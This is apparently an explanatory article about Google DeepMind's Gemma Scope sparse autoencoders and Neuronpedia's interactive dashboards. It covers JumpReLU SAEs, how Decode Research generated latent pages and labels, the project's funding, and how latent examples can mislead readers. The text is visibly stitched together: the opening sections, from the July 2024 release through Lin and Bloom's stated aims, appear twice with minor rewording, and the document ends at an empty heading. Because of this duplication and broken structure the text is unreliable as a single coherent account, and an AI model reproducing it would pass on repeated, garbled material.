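# Neuronpedia, Decode Research and the interactive launch of Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope

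## What was released in July 2024, and who did what

Gemma Scope is a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that help researchers examine the inside of a larger one. Google DeepMind published it on 31 July 2024 to go with Gemma 2, its family of freely downloadable language models. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. From the first day, anyone could also try the autoencoders in a web browser through an interactive demo on Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, had started a year earlier. Lin worked on the demo with Joseph Bloom and Curt Tigges, his colleagues at Decode Research, a small organisation that makes open tools for interpretability research.

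DeepMind and Decode split the work fairly cleanly. DeepMind trained and evaluated the autoencoders and put their weights (the numbers set by training) online. Decode built the demo and the "feature dashboards", pages that show what each part of an autoencoder responds to, and helped with the teaching material. *Gemma Scope*, the technical report (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), lists who did what at DeepMind. Senthooran Rajamanoharan developed the type of autoencoder used in the suite and led the training, Tom Lieberum led the evaluations and the writing, and Arthur Conmy led the public release of the code and weights. Lewis Smith wrote the tutorial. Neel Nanda coordinated the parties that the launch depended on.

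Google DeepMind's announcement post, *Gemma Scope* (2024), reports that the project used about 15% of the compute needed to train Gemma 2 9B, the nine-billion-parameter model in the family. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of intermediate data to disk, equivalent to roughly a million copies of English Wikipedia. Academics and independent researchers can't usually afford work on this scale, and Lieberum and colleagues gave the expense as their reason for releasing the results. The suite covers every layer and sublayer of the 2B and 9B models and a few layers of the 27B model. DeepMind trained several autoencoders for each location, over 2,000 in total, and released them under a licence that lets anyone reuse them.

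### Activations, features, latents and autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. These must somehow contain whatever the model has inferred from the text so far. A feature is a concept that researchers suppose the model represents in its activations, such as "this is about eggs" or "this sentence is false".

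A neuron, meaning a single number in the list, tends to be active for many unrelated things. Researchers had initially hoped that each neuron would stand for one feature. Instead, the activations mix features together, and nothing in them shows how to separate them.

DeepMind's post gives the example of an omelette recipe. The concept of eggs is relevant to continuing the recipe, and the theory of relativity almost certainly isn't, though it would be if the text were about Einstein. A large model may have millions of features, perhaps billions, but it uses only a few of them for any given piece of text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) exploits this. It is trained to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns during training without anyone specifying the entries. If training goes well, the activations on the recipe are rewritten as some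 amount of "eggs", some of "cooking" and some of "instructions", with everything else at zero.

Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Lieberum and colleagues chose that word to distinguish the directions an SAE learns from the features that the language model is supposed to have. Earlier papers used "feature" for both, and Neuronpedia's pages still do. Latents certainly exist, since anyone can download the files that contain them, but features are a hypothesis about the language model. Researchers, including those at Google DeepMind, hope that the easiest way for an SAE to do its job is to find the model's real features.

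Each latent in the file is a row of numbers with a position in the dictionary and no name. To learn what it responds to, someone has to run a lot of text through the language model and the SAE together, record the tokens on which the latent fires (takes a value above zero), and look at them. DeepMind's post shows one latent that fires on "Croesus" in a comparison about being rich, on "socks" in a phrase about impressing people, and on "nail" in a phrase about being exactly right. From these examples, a reader can quickly guess that it responds to idioms. But Gemma Scope has more than 30 million latents, many of them probably overlapping, and producing such examples for each is a large engineering job. Lin and Bloom had already been doing this for a much smaller model.

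### From a guessing game to a research tool

Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers use as a standard test subject. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) recalls that he started with data and code published by OpenAI's Superalignment team, added data from Nanda's neuron browser, and got informal advice from the researcher William Saunders.

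He soon turned the site into a game. Players saw the texts on which a neuron was most active and wrote an explanation of what it responded to. A language model then scored the explanation by using it to predict the neuron's activity. The game had pixel-art characters, leaderboards and an item shop. Players submitted over 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's.

On Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, one commenter enjoyed the game but couldn't see how naming neurons helped with AI safety, and asked why the network couldn't do the explaining itself. Lin answered that GPT-4 already did, but that its explanations weren't great, so he wanted people to help. That was a fair answer about quality, but it didn't explain how naming neurons helped with safety. Lin later came close to the commenter's view. He thought the game had served one facet of one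 research question, and he wanted a site that more researchers could use.

On 31 January 2024, *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions* (Lin, 2024) described Lin's exploration of an SAE that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 small, whose latents he had uploaded to the site. In February, Bloom released 12 SAEs of about 25,000 latents each in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024). They covered every layer of the model's residual stream, the running set of activations that each layer reads from and adds to. Lin and Bloom put these SAEs on Neuronpedia, creating roughly 295,000 dashboards. Bloom's SAEs were not the first on the site, but Neuronpedia changed its purpose around them. In the Manifund update that reported the upload, Lin said he was dropping the game to concentrate on tools for researchers. He credits the change to "the direction of Joseph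 Bloom".

The site had almost no money at the time. Its first Manifund grant was $2,500, paid retroactively by Austin Chen for a demo that he estimated would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 in engineering time. By 9 February 2024 Lin had spent all his grants and was paying the site's bills himself while working more than 70 hours a week. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker that supports work on AI risk among other things, then provided a year of funding.

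### What Lin and Bloom said they were trying to do

Lin and Bloom set out the new plan in *Announcing Neuronpedia* (March 2024). Lin worked full time on engineering, design and product, while Bloom was "supporting with high-level direction and product management". According to the Manifund page, Bloom tried out the tools as a working researcher, helped decide what to build first, put Lin in touch with other interpretability researchers, and trained SAEs for the site to host.

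Lin and Bloom thought the study of neural networks might need large shared databases like the ones modern biologists rely on for genes, proteins and traits, so that each lab would not have to build its own storage and viewer. The comparison probably came partly from Bloom, who studied computational biology and had worked as a data scientist with academic labs and drug companies. In a forum comment, Bloom said that geneticists needed a human genome project because sequencing was too expensive for individual actors to manage alone, and that he thought interpretability was running into the same problem. Gemma Scope, released a few months later, looks a lot like what he was asking for, with one rich laboratory paying for the raw data and a public database making it readable.

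Bloom had himself pointed out a weakness in the analogy. In February he wrote that if a biologist sequenced some DNA but couldn't put the result back into the bacterium and have it work, nobody could be sure the sequencer was any good. SAEs had roughly this problem. When he replaced GPT-2 small's real activations with his SAEs' reconstructions, the model's prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) rose from about 3.3 to as much as 3.57, depending on the layer. The reconstructions kept most of what the model needed, but he couldn't say what was in the part they lost.

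Lin and Bloom were open about this sort of doubt in March. They called themselves "cautiously optimistic" about SAEs and included the question "what if SAEs suck?" in their FAQ. They answered that the site should then help the field find out sooner, by giving researchers a place to attack SAEs and compare them with other methods. They expected some of what they built to be useless and planned to drop those parts.

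In the comments, a reader raised a more specific worry, that SAEs might be picking up patterns in the text a model processes rather than anything about how the model works. Bloom pointed to a test in which Anthropic researchers trained an SAE on a model with random weights and got noticeably different latents, many of them tied to single tokens. That is some evidence that SAEs respond to what a model has learned. But he also granted that a good model should itself capture the patterns in its data, and he wasn't sure what observation would separate the two cases. The objection seems to me especially hard for a site like Neuronpedia to answer, because a list of texts on which a latent fires looks much the same either way.

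## What was released in July 2024, and who did what

Gemma Scope is a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that help researchers examine the inside of a larger one. Google DeepMind published it on 31 July 2024 to go with Gemma 2, its family of freely downloadable language models. It is meant for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. From the first day, anyone could also try the autoencoders in an interactive demo on Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, had started a year earlier. Lin worked on the demo with Joseph Bloom and Curt Tigges, his colleagues at Decode Research, a small organisation that makes open tools for interpretability research.

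DeepMind trained and evaluated the autoencoders and put their weights (the numbers set by training) online. Decode built the demo and the "feature dashboards", pages that show what each part of an autoencoder responds to, and helped with the teaching material. *Gemma Scope*, the technical report (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), lists who did what at DeepMind. Senthooran Rajamanoharan developed the type of autoencoder used in the suite and led the training, Tom Lieberum led the evaluations and the writing, and Arthur Conmy led the public release of the code and weights. Lewis Smith wrote the tutorial. Neel Nanda coordinated the parties that the launch depended on.

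The expense of training the autoencoders explains much of this arrangement. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), the post announcing the release, Google DeepMind said the training used about 15% of the compute needed to train Gemma 2 9B, the nine-billion-parameter model in the family. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, roughly as much data as a million copies of English Wikipedia. Few researchers outside a large company can do this, and Lieberum and colleagues gave the expense as their reason for releasing the results. The suite covers every layer and sublayer of the 2B and 9B models and a few layers of the 27B model. DeepMind released several autoencoders for each location, over 2,000 in total, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them.

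### Activations, features, latents and autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. These must contain any information the model has extracted from the text so far. A feature is a concept that researchers suppose the model represents in its activations, such as "this is about eggs".

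A neuron, a single unit of the network, tends to be active for many unrelated things, although researchers initially hoped that each one would stand for one feature. The activations are a mixture of features, with nothing to mark where one stops and the next begins.

A large model may have millions of features available, perhaps billions, but it uses only a few of them on any given piece of text. In an example from DeepMind's post, the concept of eggs is relevant to continuing an omelette recipe, while the theory of relativity almost certainly isn't, though it would be if the text were about Einstein. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) exploits this. It is trained to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and it learns the dictionary during training without people specifying the entries. If all goes well, the activations on the recipe are broken down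 into amounts of "eggs", "cooking" and "instructions", with everything else at zero.

Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Lieberum and colleagues chose that word to distinguish the learned directions from the features the model is supposed to have. Earlier papers used "feature" for both, and Neuronpedia calls latents features. The latents exist in a file that anyone can download, but the model's features are hypothetical. Researchers, including those at Google DeepMind, hope that an SAE does its job best by finding the model's real features.

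In the file, a latent is a set of numbers with a position in the dictionary and no name. To learn what it responds to, someone has to run a lot of text through the language model and the SAE together, record the tokens on which the latent fires (takes a value above zero), and look at them. DeepMind's post shows the result for one latent, which fires on "Croesus" when the text compares someone's wealth to his, on "socks" when an audience is having them knocked off, and on "nail" when somebody has hit it on the head. A reader can guess within seconds that it responds to idioms. But Gemma Scope has more than 30 million latents, many of them probably overlapping, and producing those examples for each one is a large engineering job. Lin and Bloom had already been doing this for a much smaller model.

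### From a guessing game to a research tool

Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily because it is small. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that he started with data and code published by OpenAI's Superalignment team, added data from Nanda's Neuroscope, and got informal advice from the researcher William Saunders.

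He soon turned the site into a game. Players saw the texts on which a neuron was most active and wrote an explanation of what activated it. A language model then scored the explanation by using it to predict the neuron's activity. The game had pixel-art characters, leaderboards and an item shop. Players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

On Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, one commenter enjoyed the game but couldn't see how naming neurons helped with AI safety, and asked why the network couldn't do the explaining itself. Lin answered that GPT-4 already did, but its explanations weren't great, so he wanted people to write them. His answer was fair about the quality of the explanations but only partly addressed their usefulness. Lin later judged that the game had addressed one part of one research question, and he wanted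 a site that more researchers could use.

*Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions* (Lin, 31 January 2024) examines an SAE that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 small, whose latents Lin had uploaded to Neuronpedia. In February, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) presented 12 SAEs of about 25,000 latents each. They covered every layer of the model's residual stream, the running set of activations that each layer reads from and adds to. Lin and Bloom uploaded these SAEs to Neuronpedia together, creating roughly 295,000 dashboards. Bloom's SAEs were not the first on the site, but the site changed its purpose around them. In the Manifund update that reported the upload, Lin said he was dropping the game to concentrate on tools for researchers, a change he credits to "the direction of Joseph Bloom".

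Neuronpedia's first Manifund grant was $2,500, which Austin Chen paid retroactively for a demo he estimated would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 in engineering time. By 9 February 2024, Lin had used up all his grants and was covering the bills himself while working more than 70 hours a week. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI risk among other things, then provided a year of funding.

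### What Lin and Bloom said they were trying to do

Lin and Bloom (2024) set out the new plan in *Announcing Neuronpedia*, published in March 2024. They wrote that Lin worked full time on engineering, design and product, while Bloom was "supporting with high-level direction and product management". According to Lin's description on Manifund, Bloom tried out the tools as a working researcher, helped decide what to build first, put Lin in touch with other interpretability researchers, and trained SAEs for the site to host.

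Modern biologists rely on large shared databases of genes, proteins and traits, and Lin and Bloom thought the study of neural networks might benefit from something similar. The comparison probably owes something to Bloom, who studied computational biology and had worked as a data scientist with academic labs and drug companies. In a forum comment, he wrote that geneticists needed a human genome project because the work was too expensive for individual actors, and that he thought interpretability was running into the same problem. Gemma Scope looks a lot like what he was asking for, with one rich laboratory paying for the raw data and a public database making it readable.

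Bloom himself had pointed out a weakness in the analogy in February. If a biologist sequenced some DNA but couldn't reliably put the result back into the bacterium, he wrote, nobody could be sure the sequencer was working. SAEs had a similar problem. When he replaced GPT-2 small's real activations with his SAEs' reconstructions, the model's prediction error (its cross-entropy loss, where lower is better) rose from about 3.3 to as much as 3.57, depending on the layer. The reconstructions kept most of the information the model needed, but why they lost the rest was an open question.

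Lin and Bloom acknowledged this sort of doubt in March, calling themselves "cautiously optimistic" about SAEs and including the question "what if SAEs suck?" in their FAQ. They answered that the site should then help the field find out sooner, by giving researchers a place to attack SAEs and compare them with other methods. They expected some of what they built to be useless and planned to drop those parts.

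A reader raised a more specific concern in the comments, that SAEs might be picking up patterns in the text and reveal little about how the network itself works. Bloom replied that Anthropic researchers had trained an SAE on a model with random weights and got noticeably different latents, many of them tied to single tokens. That is some evidence that SAEs respond to what a model has learned. But he granted that it might be useful for a model to capture the patterns in its data, and he wasn't sure what observation would separate the two cases. The objection matters for a site like Neuronpedia because a list of texts on which a latent fires can look much the same in both cases.

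They also wrote that Neuronpedia was not an AI safety organisation. For the moment they were testing the narrower idea that the site could speed up valuable research, though they did not rule out being more ambitious later. Bloom now, however, describes Decode as an "AI Safety Research Infrastructure Org".

### Decode Research and Bloom's part in it

Decode Research is the organisation, Neuronpedia is its website, and SAELens is its code library for training, loading and analysing SAEs. According to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), Decode builds and operates the site, Lin is the primary contributor, and Ashgro Inc. is the fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives donations on Decode's behalf. Decode raises money for the site and the library together, on a donation page titled *Decode*. Bloom and David Chanin maintained SAELens as of August 2024, according to its readme.

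Decode's founding date is harder to pin down, but the middle of 2024 is a reasonable guess. Lin and Bloom didn't mention the organisation in March 2024. A fellow from the summer 2024 cohort of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, co-founded it, according to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*, which doesn't name the fellow. Bloom, also a co-founder, was in the previous winter's cohort. In the second half of 2024, Decode appeared in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), with a recommended $133,000 from the funder Jaan Tallinn.

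The people at DeepMind and Neuronpedia knew each other's work well before July. Nanda and Conmy, who both co-wrote the DeepMind report, mentored Bloom at MATS. The three of them and two others wrote a paper on SAEs for attention layers, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Lieberum and colleagues cite that paper for their choice of where to attach their own attention SAEs.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which Bloom co-authored, still listed Decode as his affiliation in January 2025. By April 2025 he was running the White Box Evaluations Team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. White-box evaluators look at a model's internals as well as its answers.

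The best evidence of what Decode did for the launch is in DeepMind's acknowledgements, which differ between the blog post and the technical report. In the blog post, the DeepMind team thanked Lin, Bloom and Tigges "at Neuronpedia" for their help with the interactive demo. In the report, they thanked the same three for the demo, for researcher tooling such as feature dashboards, and for help with educational materials. The report is the better guide to the scale of the contribution, since the dashboards were a much bigger job than the demo. Lieberum and colleagues also cite Neuronpedia as the work of "Lin and Bloom, 2023", which could mislead readers about its origins, because Lin started the site alone and Neuronpedia now asks people to cite him as its only author.

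Neither acknowledgement shows which parts Bloom did personally. The Manifund application for computing money, *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, doesn't either; it lists the three men together as the team. Based on the roles Lin and Bloom described in March, Lin probably wrote most of the site's code and Bloom had more say in what it should do. However, they gave those descriptions four months before the launch and didn't mention Tigges.

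## Turning autoencoder weights into a page for each latent

DeepMind delivered Gemma Scope as nine repositories of files on Hugging Face, a website that hosts machine-learning models. According to Google DeepMind's landing page, eight hold SAEs, sorted by model and by the part of the model they read. The ninth holds transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Decode had to turn these files into a web page for each latent.

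### What an SAE computes

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a model's activations into latent values, and a decoder, which turns latent values back into activations. Let x be the list of activations for one token. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix E and adds a list of constants b:

z = Ex + b

This gives one number for each latent, its pre-activation. The activation function, JumpReLU, compares that number with a threshold θ, which the SAE has learned separately for each latent. It keeps the number if it is above the threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero:

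fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise fᵢ = 0

The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the latents that are left, using a second matrix D and more constants c:

x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one latent, and there are many more columns than activations.

In a toy example, a model has two activations per token and its SAE has three latents. For one token, the pre-activations are (0.3, 2.0, 0.9) and the thresholds are (0.5, 1.0, 1.0). The first and third latents are below their thresholds, so they become zero, while the second keeps its value of 2.0. If the second latent's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the constants c are zero, the reconstruction is 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8), or (1.2, 1.6). If the real activations are (1.3, 1.5), each number is off by 0.1, and the squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

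The first SAEs for language models used a simpler function, ReLU, which only sets negative numbers to zero. In the toy case it would have left all three latents active. Researchers added a penalty on the sum of the latents' values to reduce the number of active latents, but this also shrinks the values of latents that should be active. JumpReLU mostly separates whether a latent is active from how strongly it is active. It also lets the number of active latents vary from token to token, unlike TopK, a rival design that keeps a fixed number.

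In training, Google DeepMind minimised this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The loss is the squared error plus a constant λ times the number of active latents (their L0). In the toy case it is 0.02 + λ. Another active latent would add λ, so it would lower the loss only if it cut the squared error by more than λ. DeepMind rescaled the activations so that their squared length averaged 1, and in one series of SAEs it set λ to 0.0006. For a middle layer of the 9B model, that left about 50 latents active on a typical token.

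The thresholds are hard to train because training adjusts each number in whichever direction lowers the loss, and a tiny change to a threshold usually affects neither the count nor the reconstruction. DeepMind therefore used straight-through estimators, which substitute an approximate slope near the threshold. The SAEs were sparse but reconstructed less well when the approximation covered too wide a range, and they weren't sparse when the range was too narrow, because the thresholds didn't train.

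### What Gemma Scope contains and what it cost

DeepMind attached SAEs at three sites in each layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP (the sublayer that processes each token separately), and the residual stream after both. Every site in the 2B and 9B models got a narrow SAE with 16,384 latents and a wider one, with 65,536 latents in the 2B model and 131,072 in the 9B. A few sites got more. The technical report lists them all, and counting one SAE for each model, layer, site and width gives these totals:

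| Gemma 2 model | Layers covered | SAEs | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | all 26 | 163 | 10.5 million |
| 9B | all 42 | 259 | 22.6 million |
| 9B, chat version | 3 | 6 | 0.4 million |
| 27B | 3 | 3 | 0.4 million |
| Total | | 431 | 33.9 million |

This leaves out the transcoders, and it fits the rounder figures that DeepMind announced.

DeepMind trained the extra SAEs partly because nobody knew how wide an SAE should be. At the same sparsity, a wider SAE reconstructs the activations better. But one latent in a narrow SAE often corresponds to several more specialised latents in a wider one, which researchers call feature splitting, so some of the extra latents are finer versions of what the narrow SAE had already found. To let others study this, DeepMind trained a series of SAEs for one middle layer of each of the two smaller models, doubling the width at each step from 16,384 to 524,288.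 It also trained three SAEs with about a million latents for each of those models.

DeepMind trained most of these SAEs several times with different values of λ, which produced 2,000 or more sets of weights, or roughly five per SAE. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* includes versions of the million-latent SAE at layer 12 of the 2B model with an average L0 of 19, 26, 58, 107 and 207. With an average of 19 active latents per token, a researcher has much less to read than with 207, but the reconstruction loses more of the information the model uses. DeepMind's team noted that the field had no agreed measure of a good SAE, which is a sensible reason to publish the whole range.

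DeepMind trained the narrowest SAEs on 4 billion tokens each, the million-latent ones on 16 billion and the rest on 8 billion. Running Gemma over that much text is expensive, so the team ran it once and saved the activations. For a single site in the 9B model, the activations from 8 billion tokens took up about 100 tebibytes of the 20-pebibyte store. But the team calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. Saving them also let the team retrain an SAE at a new sparsity level without rerunning Gemma.

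Training one SAE with 131,072 latents on 8 billion tokens would take about a day on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, at 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens, but there were over 2,000 SAEs to train. Google DeepMind put the total at about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute, not counting the compute used to generate one kind of training data for that model. The technical report puts the total at over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The two figures are compatible if Gemma 2 9B took about a third more compute than GPT-3.

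### Loading an SAE and choosing its sparsity

Decode's procedure is better documented for other SAEs than for Gemma Scope. Lin and Bloom described how they made the GPT-2 pages in *Announcing Neuronpedia*. Neuronpedia's readme, reproduced by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, gives the commands for each step, but it dates from after the launch and uses a different set of Gemma 2 2B SAEs as its example. The main evidence for Gemma Scope itself is the settings printed on its pages. Decode probably followed much the same order of steps in 2024, since its dashboard software grew out of the program used to make the GPT-2 pages.

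That program was SAE-Vis, which Callum McDougall announced in *SAE-VIS* (2024) as a way to make dashboards like those in Anthropic's research. A commenter from DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that it had saved them from writing their own. Decode adapted it into SAEDashboard, which can create dashboards at scale for any SAE in Decode's library, SAELens, according to *SAEDashboard*, its page on PyPI, the main public index of Python software.

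The first step in the readme is to add the SAE to a list in SAELens, with its location on Hugging Face, the layer it reads, its L0 and its future address on Neuronpedia. DeepMind had made this easier for Gemma Scope by folding the rescaling of the activations back into the weights after training, so anyone can apply the SAE directly to Gemma's raw activations.

Decode also had to choose among the sparsity levels. Neuronpedia uses the version with an L0 of 107 for the million-latent SAE at layer 12, 70 for a narrow SAE at layer 6, and 134 for an MLP SAE at layer 2. The SAE in the launch demo, at layer 20, has an L0 of 71. These look like compromises between readable and accurate SAEs. Making pages for every level would have multiplied the work by about five, and visitors would have had to choose between five versions of each page. As a result, most of the 2,000 weight sets have no dashboards,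 and a latent's number on Neuronpedia refers only to the version that Decode picked.

### Running text and recording what fires

Next, the software runs sample text through Gemma and the SAE and records where each latent fires. Neuronpedia's page for latent 11568 in the layer-6 SAE lists 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens. The prompts come from a version of the Pile, a large public collection of text, with the copyrighted material removed. A comparable Neuronpedia page for GPT-2 lists 24,576 prompts of the same length, about 3.1 million tokens, from OpenWebText.

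For GPT-2, Bloom said they sampled text from the model's training dataset, and the readme still recommends this. For Gemma Scope, Decode used the Pile instead. DeepMind had trained the SAEs on text like that used for the first Gemma models, and its report notes that the Pile is a different dataset. Anyone can download the Pile and repeat the exercise. But when DeepMind tested its SAEs on parts of the Pile, they damaged the model's predictions least on mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings.

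DeepMind trained the layer-6 SAE on about 850 times as many tokens as Decode used for its dashboards. In Decode's smaller sample, a latent that fires once in a million tokens would have about five examples for its page. Such latents are more common in wide SAEs, where latents tend to fire less often. Short prompts reduce the computation needed, but a 128-token prompt can't reveal that a latent depends on something 500 tokens earlier.

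For each latent, the software keeps the passages with the strongest activations and works out how often the latent fires. Latent 11568 fires on 0.078% of tokens, which would be about 3,700 tokens in a sample of that size.

The software also lists the output words that the latent promotes, which requires no sample text. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes the calculation in a July 2024 post on labelling latents. The software multiplies the latent's direction by the matrix that Gemma uses to turn its final activations into word scores, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The page shows the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring tokens. For latent 11568, the highest include "Boost", "Dash" and "dashboards". The calculation leaves out the 19 layers of Gemma between this latent and the output.

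With the settings in the readme, the software handles 128 latents at a time. An SAE with 16,384 latents needs 128 batches, and one with about a million needs 8,192. The readme's estimate is 30 minutes to a few hours per SAE, depending on the hardware and model size. Processing all 431 could take weeks on a single machine. In a 2024 version of the SAEDashboard page on PyPI, the developers' to-do list included splitting the work across jobs "so we can get this all moving much faster". When Lin and Bloom were adding SAEs by hand in March 2024, they told researchers to expect a wait of one or two weeks.

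### Writing the labels

A page of examples is slow to read, so Decode had a language model write a short label for each latent, a process known as automatic interpretation. Decode used a method that OpenAI published in 2023 for labelling neurons. The language model receives passages split into tokens, with the activation strength beside each token, and describes what the passages have in common. Lin adapted the code to work with newer models, according to Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, but kept the default prompts.

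GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled the latents on the GPT-2 pages, and Lin and Bloom admitted that the results were "not currently amazing". GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, wrote the label "terms related to dashboards and boosting" on the Gemma Scope page for latent 11568.

Price was probably a major reason for that choice. The day before Gemma Scope's launch, EleutherAI estimated that labels cost $160 per million latents with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model from Anthropic. At those rates, labelling all 34 million would cost about $5,400 or $115,000. Decode probably paid more per label, because OpenAI's format uses more text than the one EleutherAI priced. Scoring the labels with OpenAI's prediction test, the kind Neuronpedia's game had used, would have cost about 30 times as much as writing them with GPT-4o mini, even if the same model did the scoring.

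A latent's page can seem to be about different things depending on which model labelled it. For one latent in an SAE for the original Gemma 2B, Neuronpedia lists a GPT-4o mini label about economic agreements or negotiations and a GPT-4o label that reads "names of places or locations". For another latent, the GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo labels are both about small and medium-sized businesses.

Decode later changed its labelling methods. One of them, Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, gives the labelling model 24 tokens around each peak and the ten output words the latent promotes most. In November 2025, Neuronpedia announced that it had redone many of the Gemma Scope labels with a newer method designed for reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. This update covered selected layers, so labels on different layers may come from different methods.

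### Storing and indexing the pages

A script converts the finished data, which then goes into a database of latents, their activations and their labels. Each latent gets a permanent address made from the model's name, the layer and SAE set, and the latent's number in the dictionary. Visitors who don't know the number can search the labels by meaning, or run their own text and see which latents fire most, as Neuronpedia explains on its home page. A badly labelled latent is hard to find by searching the labels, even if its examples are clear.

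In March 2025, Lin put Neuronpedia's whole public dataset at just over 4 terabytes, covering 11 models and more than 60 million latents. The activations that DeepMind saved took up over 5,000 times as much space. Lin counted more than 3 billion activations in Neuronpedia's dataset, or about 50 per latent, so the site keeps a small selection of what the SAEs produce.

### The request for 40 million dashboards

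Decode applied for funding for this work on Manifund. It planned to make 40 million dashboards with automatic labels and had finished about 20% of them, or roughly 8 million. The whole site had a little over 600,000 dashboards in March 2024, less than a sixtieth of the planned number. The target is also larger than the 34 million latents listed in the technical report, and the application doesn't include a reason for the difference.

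The applicants expected to spend all the money on computing. They thought the project would probably succeed unless something very strange happened, such as computing suddenly costing ten times what they expected. They had already agreed on the amount.

Neel Nanda, who led DeepMind's interpretability team and also gave out grants through Manifund, wrote that he had suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it. His team also stood to benefit, since the dashboards would make its release more useful, and he stated his role openly on the page. Austin Chen, who had funded Neuronpedia's first grant, supported the request. He found the write-up "a bit sparse" but thought that was fine given Lin and Bloom's track record. He asked them to publish the dashboards and their data once the task was done, and to link to them from the page.

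Lin apologised and added more information and links. He said he had been cautious because DeepMind might not want some details revealed, but since Gemma Scope was already public, "there is no point in keeping details under wraps". His reply also helps to date the request. If Gemma Scope was already public when only a fifth of the dashboards existed, most of the planned pages can't have been ready on launch day.

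It is unclear whether Nanda paid. His Manifund donor page, *Neel Nanda*, lists a separate donation for SAELens and other Decode projects but none under this project's title. The work continued in some form, and by March 2025 there were more than 50 million labels across the whole site. Neuronpedia didn't add the pages for Gemma 2 27B until November 2025.

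## Using the demo and the feature browser, and how they mislead

Neuronpedia's Gemma Scope page leads to a guided demo and a feature browser. Google DeepMind presents the demo as a beginner-friendly introduction to interpretability. The demo explores Gemma 2 2B through a single SAE, which Google DeepMind's model card identifies as the one with 16,384 latents on the residual stream at layer 20. The browser, behind a button for people who already know what SAEs are, covers all the SAEs that have dashboards. Neither needs setup or a graphics processor, according to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*.

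*Making LLMs Explainable*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentioned the demo only briefly, telling readers they could "play with an interactive demo or download the weights". PAIR, a Google group that studies how people use AI, embedded the demo in an explainer and invited readers to try steering the model.

### From a sentence to a claim

Suppose a reader types a sentence full of words that start with S and looks at the SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One of the latents that fire will be number 6510, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied closely and which fires on most tokens that begin with S. This shows the reader only how this SAE decomposes these activations. Gemma might not use the latent's direction for anything, and another SAE for the same layer could decompose the activations differently.

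The reader then opens the latent's dashboard, sees a list of S-words and guesses that the latent means "starts with S". The examples are useful for forming guesses but don't test them well, because the latent fired on every example, so they can't show the S-words on which it didn't fire. They also skew towards strong activations, and the weaker ones may look different.

New text is a better test. The reader can try common and rare words that start with S, words with an S in the middle, and words like "cent" that start with the same sound but a different letter. These help check both precision, the share of the latent's firings that fit the guess, and recall, the share of fitting words on which the latent fires. A few sentences can refute a guess, but they can't show how often it fails. Measuring that requires a long list of words already labeled as fitting the guess or not, and the reader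 can fetch their activations through Neuronpedia's API.

Steering tests whether the latent's direction affects what the model writes. In a common version, the software fixes the latent's value at some number α. If the latent's value was fᵢ and its direction is dᵢ, the activations x become

x′ = x + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ

and the rest of the model runs as usual. Chanin and colleagues did something similar with letters. They set the latent for a word's real first letter to zero, turned on the latent for another letter, and asked Gemma how the word began. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, the new letter largely replaced the old one on average, but some words changed completely and others didn't change at all. A successful edit is good evidence that the model can use the direction. A failed one is harder to read, since the strength may have been wrong.

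Finally, the reader can share a link to the latent or embed its page elsewhere. The link lets someone else repeat the tests, though it adds no evidence. It should come with the test sentences, because a page's labels can change while the latent stays the same.

### Three labels for latent 2450

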